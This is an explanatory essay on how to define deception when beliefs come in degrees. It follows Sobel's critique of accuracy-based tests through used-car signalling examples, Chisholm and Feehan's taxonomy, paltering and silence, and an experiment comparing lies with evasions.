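# Deception as causing incorrect beliefs: why inaccuracy alone is the wrong test

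## Senders, receivers and what it means for a belief to be inaccurate

To deceive someone, in the ordinary sense, is to cause them to believe something false. A seller who winds back a car's mileage counter deceives the buyer about how far the car has gone. Philosophers have long tried to define this idea exactly, and it interests economists partly because consumer agencies need to know which practices are deceptive in order to enforce rules against them. In *Lying and Deception in Games*, the economist Joel Sobel (2020) keeps the ordinary idea that deception works through incorrect beliefs, but argues that inaccuracy alone is the wrong test for it. His argument depends on what "incorrect" can mean when beliefs come in degrees, as when a listener is two-thirds sure of something.

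The Oxford English Dictionary defines deceiving as "To cause to believe what is false". That is too broad, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). A white object that looks red in a certain light would count as a deceiver. So would Steffi, who tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but her words leave Paul expecting a talk on C. S. Lewis. The traditional philosophical definition excludes both cases by requiring that the deceiver intentionally cause someone to have a false belief, and know or believe that it is false. Some philosophers reject this requirement and hold that Steffi did deceive Paul.

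On either definition "deceive" is a success verb, as "persuade" is. An attempt that produces no false belief is only an attempt.

### Lying and deceiving

To lie, in Sobel's sense, is to say something one believes is false. Many philosophers add that the liar must intend the hearer to believe it. On either definition, a lie can fail to deceive. If Sophie knows she got homework today but tells Nicole that she did not, and Nicole does not believe her, Sophie has lied without deceiving Nicole.

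Jean-Paul Sartre's short story *The Wall* contains an odder case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses. Fascist guards interrogate a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, about where his comrade Gris is. Ibbieta thinks Gris is with his cousins, so he tells the guards that Gris is hiding in the cemetery. By chance Gris is there, and the guards arrest him. Ibbieta lied, but the guards formed a true belief about where Gris was.

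Deceiving without lying is just as easy. John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen Valentino, her former boyfriend, this week. She answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she also had a date with him the night before. If John concludes that she has not seen him, Mary has deceived him with a true statement. Deception does not require words either. In Kant's example, a man packs a bag as though for a holiday in order to catch a thief.

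Sobel explains the difference with a classification from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who distinguished what a speaker says from how the audience interprets it and from what happens as a result. Lying concerns what the speaker says, so one can identify a lie by comparing the statement's accepted meaning with what the speaker believes is true, without considering the audience. Deception concerns how the audience interprets the statement, so identifying it requires some account of how the audience forms beliefs. If sellers always inflate their claims and buyers always discount them correctly, the sellers are lying but not deceiving anyone.

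Sobel's definition of lying leaves out the speaker's intentions, unlike much of the philosophical tradition. Some evidence from ordinary usage supports him. The linguists Coleman and Kay wrote eight stories covering every combination of whether a statement is false, whether the speaker believes it is false, and whether the speaker means to deceive. They asked people which stories contained lies. All three features affected the answers, but the speaker's belief had the largest effect.

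The separation between lying and deceiving has practical consequences, as a model in *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) shows. In the model, someone such as a manager reporting to investors faces one penalty for lying and another for deceiving. The lying penalty grows with the square of the distance between the report and the one that the language prescribes. The deception penalty grows with the square of the gap between what the audience comes to expect and what the manager privately expects. A report can incur either penalty without the other. Suppose every referee adds ten points to a candidate's mark and every employer subtracts ten. The inflated mark is then untrue but misleads nobody, and a referee who reports the real mark makes the employer underestimate the candidate.

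In this model, the penalties for lying and for deception have opposite effects. The available language describes the facts imperfectly, so a manager who fears the lying penalty sticks to the prescribed words and passes on their imperfections. The report then contains less exaggeration but also less information. A heavier deception penalty leads the manager to exaggerate more, in a predictable way, and makes the report more informative.

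### The sender-receiver model

Economists take their account of the audience from a two-party model. In the version Sobel and Crawford (1982) developed in *Strategic Information Transmission*, a better-informed sender sends a signal to a receiver, whose action then determines how well both of them do. Philosophers use related models. David Lewis used signalling games to explain what it is for a signal to have a meaning, and Brian Skyrms later elaborated his analysis, as *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”* recounts.

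In a used car sale, for example, the state is whether the car is sound or faulty. The seller (the sender) knows the state, but the buyer (the receiver) doesn't. The buyer starts with a prior, which is the probability he gives each state before the seller says anything. Half the cars on the market are sound, so his prior is 1/2 for each state. The seller then sends a message, "sound" or "faulty". The buyer uses the message to revise his probabilities, which gives him his posterior, and then decides what to do.

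How far he should revise depends on how sellers behave. A strategy for the sender is a rule that specifies a message for every possible state, or the probabilities with which she picks among several messages. In this market the seller of a sound car always says "sound". The seller of a faulty car says "sound" half the time and "faulty" half the time. (The receiver has a strategy too, a rule that specifies a decision for every message he might hear.)

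Bayes's rule combines the prior with the sender's strategy. Write P(θ) for the prior probability of a state θ, and σ(m | θ) for the probability that the sender sends message m when the state is θ. The posterior probability of θ after m is then

μ(θ | m) = σ(m | θ) P(θ) ÷ the sum of σ(m | θ′) P(θ′) over all states θ′.

The numerator is how often the state and the message occur together, and the denominator is how often the message occurs at all. A 2025 MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on cheap talk, in which sending a message does not itself reduce the sender's payoff, describes an adviser who recommends cutting interest rates whatever the condition of the economy. For this adviser, σ(m | θ) is 1 in every state, so the denominator is 1, the posterior equals the prior, and the listener learns nothing from the recommendation.

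In an equilibrium, neither the sender nor the receiver can gain by changing only their own strategy, and the receiver's beliefs follow from the sender's actual strategy by Bayes's rule. The rule cannot be applied to a message that is never sent, because that would mean dividing by zero, so the receiver may believe anything after such a message. This problem does not arise in the car market, because sellers use both messages.

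Equilibrium rules out some ways of reporting. In the same MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, the receiver wants his decision to equal the state, a number t, while the adviser always wants it higher by a fixed amount β. If she reported t exactly and he acted on her report, she could get the decision she wants by reporting t + β instead, so exact honesty cannot be an equilibrium. Vaguer reporting can be an equilibrium. Sobel and Crawford showed that in their model the sender in effect divides the range of states into segments and reports only which segment contains the true state.

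### When a belief is inaccurate

Sobel sorts beliefs by the probability that the receiver gives to the true state after hearing the message:

- A belief is accurate if that probability is 1.
- It is inaccurate if the probability is anything below 1.
- It is completely inaccurate if the probability is 0.

Completely inaccurate beliefs are therefore an extreme case of inaccurate beliefs. The classification does not grade beliefs between the extremes, so a receiver who assigns the truth a probability of 99 per cent and one who assigns it 1 per cent both hold inaccurate beliefs.

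This use of "inaccurate" is stricter than the everyday one. If a forecaster puts the chance of rain at 90 per cent, on evidence that supports exactly that figure, and it rains, her belief is inaccurate in this sense even though she made no mistake. Sobel has a separate term for what she got right. He calls a belief rational if it agrees with Bayes's rule, given the prior and the sender's strategy. A rational receiver knows the sender's strategy and updates by the rule. He makes the best use of what he hears but may still be uncertain.

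The opposite type is the credulous receiver, who takes each message at its accepted meaning. Sobel assumes a common language in which every set of states has a message that both parties understand to mean "the state is in this set". The message is true if the set contains the true state, a lie if it doesn't, and the whole truth if the set contains only the true state. A credulous receiver rules out every state outside the set and keeps the relative odds of the others, without considering why the sender chose that message. Suppose a car might be sound (probability 1/2), need new brakes (1/4) or need a new engine (1/4). A credulous buyer who hears "it needs work" rules out that the car is sound and gives probability 1/2 to each of the other possibilities.

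The more honest the speaker is, the more accurate such a listener's belief will be. A lie leaves him with a completely inaccurate belief, a true statement that leaves out part of the truth leaves him with an inaccurate one, and the whole truth leaves him with an accurate one. These results follow from the definitions, and they hold only because he believes whatever he hears.

### Two buyers and the word "sound"

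Back in the market with two kinds of car, take 100 cars. Fifty are sound, and their sellers all say "sound". Of the fifty faulty ones, 25 come with the word "sound" and 25 with the word "faulty". A buyer therefore hears "sound" 75 times, and in 50 of those cases the car is sound. Bayes's rule gives the same answer:

μ(sound | "sound") = (1 × 1/2) ÷ (1 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = (1/2) ÷ (3/4) = 2/3.

A rational buyer who hears "sound" assigns probability 2/3 to the car being sound. If he hears "faulty", he is certain that the car is faulty, because no seller of a sound car calls it faulty. A credulous buyer is certain of whatever the seller says.

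The two buyers part company only over the word "sound". Measured against the true state of the car, their beliefs come out as follows.

| Car | Seller says | Share of all cars | Rational buyer's probability for the true state | Credulous buyer's probability for the true state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | "sound" | 1/2 | 2/3 (inaccurate) | 1 (accurate) |
| Faulty | "sound" | 1/4 | 1/3 (inaccurate) | 0 (completely inaccurate) |
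| Faulty | "faulty" | 1/4 | 1 (accurate) | 1 (accurate) |

Sobel uses the same pattern of messages in his examples, with two unnamed states and no figures, and remarks that it is easy to find preferences that make it an equilibrium. For the car market, suppose that buyers are rational and will pay $9,000 for a car they know to be sound, nothing for one they know to be faulty, and a proportionate amount when they are unsure. A car described as sound then sells for $6,000. Suppose also that a seller who calls a faulty car sound can expect to pay $6,000 in fines. The seller of a faulty car makes nothing whichever word she uses, so she has no reason to stop saying each half the time. The seller of a sound car gets $6,000 for saying "sound" and nothing for saying "faulty", so she has no reason to change either. The buyers know all this and pay what the cars are worth on average, so nobody gains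 by behaving differently.

In the top row of the table, the seller of a sound car tells the whole truth, in a word whose meaning nobody disputes, yet the rational buyer still gives a probability of 1/3 to the car being faulty. She can't say anything in this market that would make his belief more accurate, because her only other word is "faulty". He doubts that the car is sound because sellers of faulty cars use the same word half the time. The credulous buyer ignores those sellers, so when the car is sound, his belief is more accurate than the rational buyer's.

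## Why inaccuracy catches too much or too little

The seller of the sound car told the whole truth, and the rational buyer still formed an inaccurate belief. If leaving someone with an inaccurate belief were enough for deception, she would have deceived him. Sobel rejects that definition and the obvious stricter version of it.

The first definition, the weak test, counts a message as deceptive if it leaves the receiver with an inaccurate belief, meaning one that gives the true state a probability below 1. The strict test requires a completely inaccurate belief, one that gives the true state a probability of 0.

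### The argument step by step

Sobel's argument takes up only a few sentences of his paper. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. To deceive someone is, at least in part, to give them an incorrect belief.
2. "Incorrect" could mean inaccurate, or it could mean completely inaccurate.
3. In the situations worth studying, receivers usually hold inaccurate beliefs. The weak test therefore counts too many messages as deceptive.
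4. Receivers hardly ever hold completely inaccurate beliefs, unless they are extremely naive or have the wrong model of the situation. The strict test therefore counts too few.
5. So a definition of deception needs some other sense in which a belief can be incorrect.

He is slightly more cautious about step 3 than step 4, saying only that the weak test is "likely to be too broad".

Step 3 depends on how people communicate when their interests differ. A rational receiver can end up certain of the truth in every state only if the sender uses a different message in each state. Economists call an equilibrium where this happens separating. Sobel and Crawford's model has no separating equilibrium because its sender is tempted to exaggerate. Similarly, if a poker player bet heavily only on strong hands, her opponents would learn to fold, so she sometimes bets heavily on a weak hand too. Under the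 weak test, she deceives them even when her hand is strong, because a heavy bet leaves them unsure what she holds.

Receivers can be uncertain even when their interests don't conflict with the sender's. Sobel's basic model assumes that the sender knows the state, but many senders don't. A forecaster who announces a 90 per cent chance of rain may be passing on everything she knows, yet she counts as a deceiver under the weak test whether or not it rains.

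Step 4 follows from Bayes's rule. Sobel assumes that every state has a positive prior. If the sender sometimes sends m when the true state is θ, then σ(m | θ) is also positive. The numerator of the posterior is the product of these two, so the posterior is positive as well. A rational buyer who knows that some sellers of faulty cars say "sound" can't rule out that he is talking to one of them. He could form a completely inaccurate belief only if the seller departed from the strategy he expects, and in equilibrium she gains nothing by doing so.

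### Verdicts in the car market

These are the results of the two tests in the market with fifty sound and fifty faulty cars. The number in brackets is the probability the buyer assigns to the car's true state.

| Car | Seller says | Rational buyer, weak test | Rational buyer, strict test | Credulous buyer, weak test | Credulous buyer, strict test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | "sound" | deception (2/3) | none (2/3) | none (1) | none (1) |
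| Faulty | "sound" | deception (1/3) | none (1/3) | deception (0) | deception (0) |
| Faulty | "faulty" | none (1) | none (1) | none (1) | none (1) |

When the buyers are rational, 75 of the 100 sellers count as deceivers under the weak test, even though 50 of those 75 told the whole truth. Under the strict test, no seller counts as a deceiver, even though 25 sellers lied and each of their buyers paid $6,000 for a worthless car.

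When buyers are credulous, both tests identify exactly the 25 liars. This market has only two states and each message names one of them, so a credulous buyer is always certain of one state and never holds the intermediate probabilities at which the tests give different results.

### Where naivety comes in

If deception means causing incorrect beliefs, the number of messages that deceive depends on what "incorrect" means. Almost every message deceives if a belief is incorrect whenever it gives the truth a probability below 1, and almost none does if the probability has to be 0. Because no single meaning gives both results, they can't be combined to show that nobody can deceive a sensible person. A rational buyer who hears "sound" about a faulty car has an inaccurate belief, even though he isn't naive.

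Naivety matters only for the claim about probability 0. Under the weak test, naivety can even protect the seller, as when her car is sound.

Some economists use "false belief" in another sense. Sobel quotes Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, who treat beliefs as false when they conflict with the prior information and the equilibrium strategies. Sobel would call these beliefs not rational. Their definition alone makes it impossible to deceive a rational receiver in equilibrium.

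Sobel also mentions having a wrong model, which is a different failing from naivety. A buyer might apply Bayes's rule perfectly but wrongly think that inspectors keep every seller honest. When he hears "sound" he rules out a fault, just as the credulous buyer does. But he counts as deceived under the strict test only if he is completely wrong. Suppose he thinks that only five of the fifty sellers of faulty cars say "sound", when in fact 25 do. He then expects 55 cars to be called "sound", 50 of them correctly, so he gives a probability of 5/55, about 9 per cent, to the car being faulty. If it is faulty, he is badly mistaken because he underestimated how often sellers lie, yet he does not count as deceived under the strict test.

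### True statements to a credulous buyer

The strict test can also fail with fully credulous buyers if sellers have options besides lying and telling the whole truth. Suppose a car is equally likely to be sound, have bad brakes or have a bad engine. A seller whose car has bad brakes says "the engine is good".

Her statement is true. A credulous buyer rules out the bad engine and gives each of the other two states, including the true one, a probability of 1/2. Because 1/2 is more than 0, this isn't deception under the strict test. Yet she hasn't told him about the one thing wrong with the car, and he now thinks there is a 1/2 chance that nothing is wrong with it.

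The same thing happens with any true statement, because only a lie leaves a credulous receiver with a completely inaccurate belief. For such receivers, the strict test counts only lies as deception, so it treats lying and deceiving as the same thing, while the weak test counts everything short of the whole truth as deception.

One could argue that the seller with the bad brakes didn't deceive anyone, because the buyer's probability for bad brakes rose from 1/3 to 1/2 and he now knows more than he did. That position is reasonable but needs an argument, and the strict test rules out the opposite view by definition. Regulators hold that opposite view in some cases. The US Federal Trade Commission states explicitly, in guidelines that Sobel discusses, that leaving out information may be deceptive.

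### Errors the sender did not cause

Both tests depend only on the receiver's final belief. Sobel points out that if the receiver would have believed the same thing whatever the sender said, the sender is not responsible for the error.

A buyer who ignores sellers keeps his prior of 1/2 whatever they say. Under the weak test, every seller deceives him, including one who says "faulty" about a faulty car. Another buyer is certain that cars of a particular make never go wrong, so he always gives a fault probability 0. Under the strict test, even a seller who openly admits to a fault counts as having deceived him. Sobel concludes that deception is possible only if the receiver responds differently to different messages.

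The ordinary definition already contains the word "cause", so a defender of either test could add that the message must have caused the inaccuracy. The honest seller of a sound car would then not count as deceptive, since the buyer's doubts came from his prior beliefs and the habits of other sellers. But deciding what a message caused requires comparing the resulting belief with either the buyer's earlier belief or the belief he would have had after a different message, and neither test includes such a comparison. The addition also wouldn't fix the strict test's main fault, which is that it is too narrow, because an extra condition can't broaden a test.

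### Outright belief in a falsehood

Sobel also criticizes the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition of deception. He writes that its "false beliefs" appear to correspond to what he calls inaccurate beliefs, which would make the definition too broad for many strategic settings.

Inaccurate beliefs, in Sobel's classification, probably don't correspond to false beliefs. Williamson (2020) observes in *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief* that philosophers who discuss norms of belief often explain that they mean outright belief rather than a mere degree of belief. In this sense, a person has a false belief if they believe something that isn't so, but not if they are merely less than certain of something that is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes being ignorant from being mistaken with an example about Estonia, whose capital is Tallinn. A person is ignorant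 if they don't know what the capital is, and mistaken if they believe it is Riga. Sobel's classification counts both as having inaccurate beliefs.

Cohen (2020), in *Manipulation and Deception*, prefers to define deception as the intentional act of "convincing another of a falsehood". The honest seller doesn't do this, because the only falsehood in question is that her car is faulty, and the buyer thinks it probably isn't.

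If "belief" means outright belief, Sobel's objection to the weak test therefore doesn't apply to the philosophers' definition, but his objection to the strict test might. Someone who is certain of a falsehood gives the truth a probability of 0, so if outright belief requires certainty, the philosophers' definition is as narrow as the strict test. Whether it does is an old puzzle. According to Moss's *Full Belief and Loose Speech*, fully believing something seems incompatible with doubting it, yet it also seems that no interesting kind of belief could require complete certainty. For example, people believe that their car is where they parked it, but few are completely certain of it.

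### A threshold for belief

One compromise is to say that believing something means being confident enough of it. Silva (2024) reviews this idea in *The Lockean Thesis* and reports little agreement on the threshold, except that it lies somewhere between 0.5 and 1. If the threshold were 0.9, a message would deceive if it left the receiver more than 90 per cent confident of something false.

This is an improvement. The honest seller of the sound car no longer counts as a deceiver, because the buyer is only one-third confident that her car is faulty. A seller who lies to a credulous buyer still counts as one, and so does a seller who lies to the buyer with the slightly wrong model, because that buyer ends up 50/55, or 91 per cent, confident that a faulty car is sound.

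Under the middle test, even a true statement can count as deception. In a variant of the three-state example, 85 of 100 cars are sound, five have bad brakes and ten have bad engines. A credulous buyer is at first 85 per cent confident that the car is sound. When the seller of a car with bad brakes says "the engine is good", the buyer rules out the ten bad engines and becomes 85/90, or 94 per cent, confident. Her true statement has taken him over the threshold into a false belief. With equal priors, the same words left him at 50 per cent, so by this test she would not have deceived him.

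The test needs some care when there are many possible states. Silva describes a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner. You can be 99.9 per cent confident that any given ticket will lose. One of them will win, though nobody has misinformed you. Now suppose a friend who has seen the draw truthfully tells you that the winner is one of twenty tickets. You are then 95 per cent confident that each of the twenty lost, including the one that won. By the middle test your friend has deceived you, even though she made you fifty times as confident in the truth.

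We can avoid this result by counting a falsehood only if the message raises the listener's confidence in it above the threshold. Your friend's message then doesn't count, because your confidence that the winning ticket would lose was already above 90 per cent, and your friend lowered it. But a message that only sustains an existing false belief no longer counts either.

The middle test still misses the case that was a problem for the strict test. The rational buyer who hears "sound" about a faulty car is only two-thirds confident of the falsehood, so by this test the seller who lied to him has not deceived him. The verdict also depends oddly on the number of liars. Suppose just five of the fifty sellers of faulty cars say "sound", and rational buyers know this. The buyers are then 91 per cent confident in any car described as sound, and all five liars count as deceivers. If a sixth seller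 starts lying, the buyers' confidence drops to 50/56, or 89 per cent, and none of the six counts as a deceiver.

Buyers in a market known for lying are on their guard, but they still can't tell which cars are faulty. A defender of the threshold might accept the result it gives here by comparing these buyers to employers who discount inflated references. But an employer who subtracts exactly ten points arrives at the candidate's real mark, while the car buyer's discount only lowers the price he will pay for every car described as sound.

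In *Lying, risk and accuracy*, Krauss (2017) raises a related objection to cut-offs. If someone defined theft as taking property worth at least $100, they would have to explain why taking $40 didn't count. Krauss is objecting to the requirement that a liar believe her statement to be false, but a threshold for the victim's belief is just as hard to justify.

### Shaken confidence

Some philosophers would drop the threshold altogether and say that a speaker can deceive someone by making them more confident of a falsehood, even if they never come to believe it. Marsili's *Lying and Certainty* gives the example of Pietro, a lottery winner who is about to post his ticket to the right address to claim the prize. Luca wants to steal the ticket, so he says he thinks the address is a different one. He wants Pietro to become unsure enough to go out and check, leaving the ticket behind. He doesn't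 want Pietro to believe him, because Pietro would then post the ticket to the wrong address.

Pietro never becomes 90 per cent confident of a wrong address, so by the middle test there is no deception here. Marsili thinks that, in an obvious sense, Luca meant to deceive Pietro, and Krauss finds the arguments for that view convincing in most such cases. Thomas Carson, another philosopher who has written on the definition of lying, disagrees.

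*Knowledge‐lies re‐examined* (2017) offers a different account of such lies, in which the liar wants the hearer to stop trusting anything anyone says on the subject. He isn't trying to provide evidence for the falsehood.

In the sender-receiver model, it is hard to separate making someone unsure from misleading them. The receiver's probabilities add up to 1, so any confidence Pietro loses in the right address has to go to the wrong ones. To say that Luca made him unsure without misleading him, we need an account of belief that includes more than probabilities. Silva mentions dualists, who hold that belief and confidence are different attitudes with different roles. A dualist can define deception as causing an outright false belief and ignore thresholds, but that definition can't be applied in a model that includes only the receiver's probabilities.

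### Why moving the cut-off does not help

Perhaps a threshold of 0.9 is too high. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* describes a proposal that people should believe whatever they think is more likely true than false, which sets the threshold at 1/2. This works well in the original car market. The liar leaves a rational buyer two-thirds confident of a falsehood, while the honest seller leaves him only one-third confident of one, so only the liar counts as a deceiver.

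But this success depends on the mix of cars. Suppose 20 cars are sound and 80 are faulty, and half the sellers of faulty cars still say "sound". A buyer now hears "sound" 60 times, and it is true 20 times. So when the seller of a sound car tells the whole truth, a rational buyer is still two-thirds confident that her car is faulty, and she counts as a deceiver under a threshold of 1/2.

The liar in the original market also left her buyer with a probability of 1/3 for the truth. The two buyers' beliefs are equally inaccurate, though one heard a lie and the other the whole truth. No cut-off based only on the buyer's final probability for the truth can separate these sellers. Counting only newly acquired falsehoods does separate them, but it takes account of what each buyer believed beforehand. The sellers also differ in what else they could have said. Saying "faulty" would have made the liar's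 buyer certain of the truth, but the honest seller's buyer certain of a falsehood.

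## Deception that creates no new false belief

A buyer wrongly believes that a car has never been in a crash. When he picks up the service records, which show that it has, the seller distracts him by suggesting a test drive, and he never returns to them. He already held the false belief, and she did not make him more confident in it. Under a rule that counts only new false beliefs, she did not deceive him, although most people would say she did.

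In 1977 the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan proposed a much wider definition of deception, which covers her case and many others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews the definition and the objections to it.

### Chisholm and Feehan's kinds

Chisholm and Feehan distinguish eight kinds of deception. The person deceived may gain a false belief, keep one, lose a true belief or fail to gain one. The deceiver can either bring about each of these results (deception by commission) or let it happen (deception by omission).

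| Effect on the other person | By acting | By letting it happen |
|---|---|---|
| He gains a false belief | Telling a credulous buyer that a faulty car is sound | Saying nothing while he reads that your chief executive resigned for health reasons, when you know the company forced her out |
| He keeps a false belief | Drawing a buyer away from records that would correct him | Not correcting a child who believes in Santa Claus |
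| He loses a true belief | Distracting a forgetful person so that a memory slips away for good | Not stopping something else from distracting him |
| He never gains a true belief | Hiding the part of the newspaper that reports a distant earthquake | Not mentioning the earthquake |

Chisholm and Feehan call deception positive when the person ends up with a false belief, and negative when the person only ends up without a true one. They don't require the deceiver to intend either result. Sakama and Caminada (2010), in *The Many Faces of Deception*, translated this scheme into a formal logic of action and belief. They describe deception as a matter of causal reasoning that is nonmonotonic, meaning that a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion.

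Causing someone to keep a false belief is the easiest addition to accept. The test is whether the person would have given up the belief if the deceiver had not acted. The buyer would have given his up if he had read the records. Thomas Carson's definition includes causing someone to "persist in believing" a falsehood, and James Mahon, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, has a similar clause in his.

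Neither of their definitions covers negative deception. Mahon objects that hiding a newspaper from someone keeps him ignorant of the earthquake it reports but doesn't leave him with a false belief about it. He gives the example of the film *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, in which a company called Lacuna erases its clients' memories of past relationships. Lacuna makes them ignorant of their own past, but it doesn't deceive them. Chisholm and Feehan concede that Augustine and Aquinas did not call hiding the truth deception. Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, discusses preventing true beliefs as a separate concept.

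The Lacuna example is weaker than it looks, because the clients asked for the treatment. Someone who secretly erased a rival's memory of an appointment would seem much more like a deceiver. But that may be because the rival would then falsely believe he was free that afternoon, which would make this a case of positive deception.

The best argument for the wider definition is that ignorance can do as much harm as error. A driver who has never heard that a bridge is unsafe is in as much danger as one who believes it is safe. *Is Making People Ignorant as Bad as Deceiving Them?* treats deceiving as one way of making or keeping people ignorant. When James Clapper, the US Director of National Intelligence, falsely told Congress that the National Security Agency did not collect data on millions of Americans, he kept the public ignorant of the surveillance by trying to make them believe it wasn't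 happening. The comparison helps explain why hiding a fact can be as bad as lying about it, but it doesn't show that both are deception, just as theft and vandalism are different offences even though both can leave the owner without a car.

Mahon also requires a deceiver to bring about the evidence on which the false belief rests. Andrew doesn't deceive Ben if he operates on Ben's brain so that Ben comes to believe there are vampires in England. If he gets Ben to read a book arguing that there are, he deceives Ben only if he wrote the book himself. This requirement makes it hard to count omissions as deception, since a person who stays silent doesn't seem to bring about any evidence.

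### When silence deceives

Nobody in this dispute denies that most silence is innocent. In *Secrets vs. Lies*, Mahon imagines a passenger talking to a stranger on an aeroplane. If she doesn't mention her salary or her inoperable tumour, she is being reticent, not deceptive. Mahon's explanation, which comes partly from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, is that everyone knows the conventions about what people leave unsaid, so the stranger doesn't expect to hear these things. If the passenger keeps the diagnosis from her son, she may be keeping a secret, but Mahon doesn't count that as deception either.

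He argues that keeping a secret from someone, unlike deceiving them, doesn't require any effect on them. Suppose two friends of yours are divorcing, and I know but don't tell you. Unknown to me, you have already heard. You can still accuse me of keeping a secret from you, although I have had no effect on what you believe.

Mahon counts withholding information as attempted deception when the person withholding it intends the other person to believe something false. Carson thinks that whether withholding is deception can also depend on what the other person is entitled to expect. He gives the example of a tax adviser who knows of an exemption that would save her client a lot of money and doesn't mention it. Carson says she deceives the client, because he clearly expects her to tell him and her silence makes him believe he can't save any more tax. Mahon discusses this example in *Lying and Deception*,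 in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

The sender-receiver model supports his claim about the belief. Suppose the client at first thinks there is a 1/2 chance of an exemption he could claim, and that advisers who know of one mention it nine times out of ten. Of 100 clients like him, 50 have an exemption, and five of those don't hear about it. The 50 without one hear nothing either. After silence, then, he should put the probability that he has an exemption at 5/55, or 9 per cent. His confidence in the falsehood that he has no exemption has risen from 50 to 91 per cent without anyone saying a word. If advisers never mentioned exemptions, their silence would leave his confidence at 50 per cent, much as the stranger learns nothing about the passenger's health from her silence.

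Silence can be evidence because of what people in the speaker's position usually say. This partly meets Mahon's condition about method.

Mahon's main reply to Carson concerns intention, though, and the arithmetic doesn't address it. Carson allows that people can withhold information without intending to deceive. Mahon doubts that the client's expectation or the adviser's duty proves that the adviser intended the client to believe anything false. Carson relies on a similar distinction when he discusses a witness who testifies falsely because the defendant will otherwise kill him. In Carson's view, the witness lies without intending to deceive, since the testimony itself saves his life and the jury's false belief is only a side effect. An adviser who kept quiet to avoid paperwork could likewise say that she didn't intend to deceive her client.

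If deception requires an intention, Mahon seems to be right that the tax case is underdescribed, because we would need to know why she said nothing. On Chisholm and Feehan's definition, which requires no intention, she deceived the client whatever her reason.

Cox and Fritz (2016) write in *Should non-disclosures be considered as morally equivalent to lies* that people often condemn doctors who lie outright to patients but tend to be less critical of doctors who deceive without lying. Non-disclosures that have been challenged include failing to tell patients about a resuscitation decision and withholding information about medical errors. Definitions written for AI systems also differ on how to treat non-disclosure. *AgentDecept* (2026) counts silence as concealment only if the system knew a material fact and the context would leave the user with a false understanding, while *From Hallucination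 to Scheming* (2026) classes failing to provide relevant true information as a mechanism of deception.

### Paltering

In Carson's second case of withholding, the withholder also speaks. On a solemn occasion, he asserts a claim he sincerely believes, without mentioning that there are serious reasons to doubt it. He wants his audience to think the evidence is strong and unambiguous. Mahon agrees that this is attempted deception, but says the speaker is trying to deceive people about the evidence, and that calling this withholding misdescribes it.

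Paltering means using a true statement to create a false belief. When John asked Mary about Valentino, she paltered by saying that Valentino had been ill. An academic palters if she books a hotel room as "Dr." so that the staff will take her for a physician, who is likely to be richer. Bill Clinton's statement that "there is no improper relationship" was true when he made it, because the relationship had already ended.

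A palter usually creates a new false belief, so it counts as deception even on the narrow definitions. But it is awkward for the sender-receiver model, because the credulous receiver is partly immune to it. Suppose a listener gives probability 1/2 to Clinton never having had the relationship, 1/4 to its being over and 1/4 to its still going on. If he takes the words at their accepted meaning, he rules out only the last, and the probability he gives to the truth, that the relationship is over, rises from 1/4 to 1/3. To be fooled completely, he has to go beyond the words and reason that a man whose relationship had ended would have said so. The tax adviser's client reasons the same way about the adviser's silence. An even more suspicious listener would notice the present tense.

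A double bluff misleads only a listener who distrusts the speaker. Pavel tells Trofim, truthfully, that he is going to Pinsk. He expects Trofim, who distrusts him, to conclude that he is going to Minsk. A listener who believed Pavel would get the destination right.

Cohen defines deception as convincing someone of a falsehood. He counts what competent listeners would ordinarily take a statement to convey as part of what it communicates, so a palter communicates something false. The same rule leads him to exclude some cases in which a person deliberately causes a false belief. In one, a seller makes her house smell of fresh pine because she has read that this raises buyers' estimates of its value, and buyers then overestimate it. In another, a drug company makes its tranquillisers blue because people associate blue with calm, and customers wrongly think them stronger than a rival's otherwise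 identical orange pills. Cohen calls these cases manipulation, not deception, because a smell or a colour has no content that could be true or false. For him, "causes a false belief" is therefore too broad a test for deception.

### How people choose between lies, partial truths and silence

*Deceptive Communication* (Alempaki, Burdea and Read, 2021) tested whether people are as willing to deceive by paltering or silence as by lying, in three experiments with 3,615 participants. It used a definition of deception based on Sobel's, under which silence deceives if the sender could have left the receiver closer to the truth by speaking.

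The game used a wheel with 11 red and nine blue segments. A spin selected one segment, and the receiver had to guess its colour. He earned £2 if he was right and £1 if he was wrong. The sender earned £2 if he guessed red and £1 if he guessed blue, whatever the true colour. She could see the colours of 14 segments (six red, eight blue) but not the other six (five red, one blue).

Senders had a choice only when they saw a blue segment. Every sender could then say truthfully that it was blue. The experimenters gave each of them one alternative, which depended on her group:

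- a direct lie, that the segment was red
- feigned ignorance, "I don't know the colour of the segment"
- a partial truth, that the segment was more likely to be red than blue
- silence.

The partial truth is a palter, since red segments did outnumber blue ones on the wheel. In the three evasion groups, senders who couldn't see the colour sent the same evasive message automatically, so an evasive sender could pass for an uninformed one. Offering a single alternative also let the experimenters measure how willing people were to use each method without the methods competing.

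In the first experiment, with 1,210 participants, senders chose the partial truth 13 percentage points more often, and silence 12.5 points more often, than senders in the lying group chose the lie. These figures adjust for age, sex, education and what senders expected others to do. Feigned ignorance is also a lie, but about what the sender knows rather than about the colour. It was only 3.6 points more common than the direct lie, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

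Senders evaded even though, if anything, they expected a direct lie to produce more guesses of red. They were right. In the experiment on receivers, direct lies persuaded the most people, and partial truths persuaded more than feigned ignorance or silence did. Alempaki and colleagues conclude that evading is psychologically easier than lying. Part of the difficulty is the fear of looking dishonest. When senders knew that the receiver would later find out whether they had seen the colour, the gap between lying and evading shrank. Silence was no longer significantly more common than lying, but partial truths still were.

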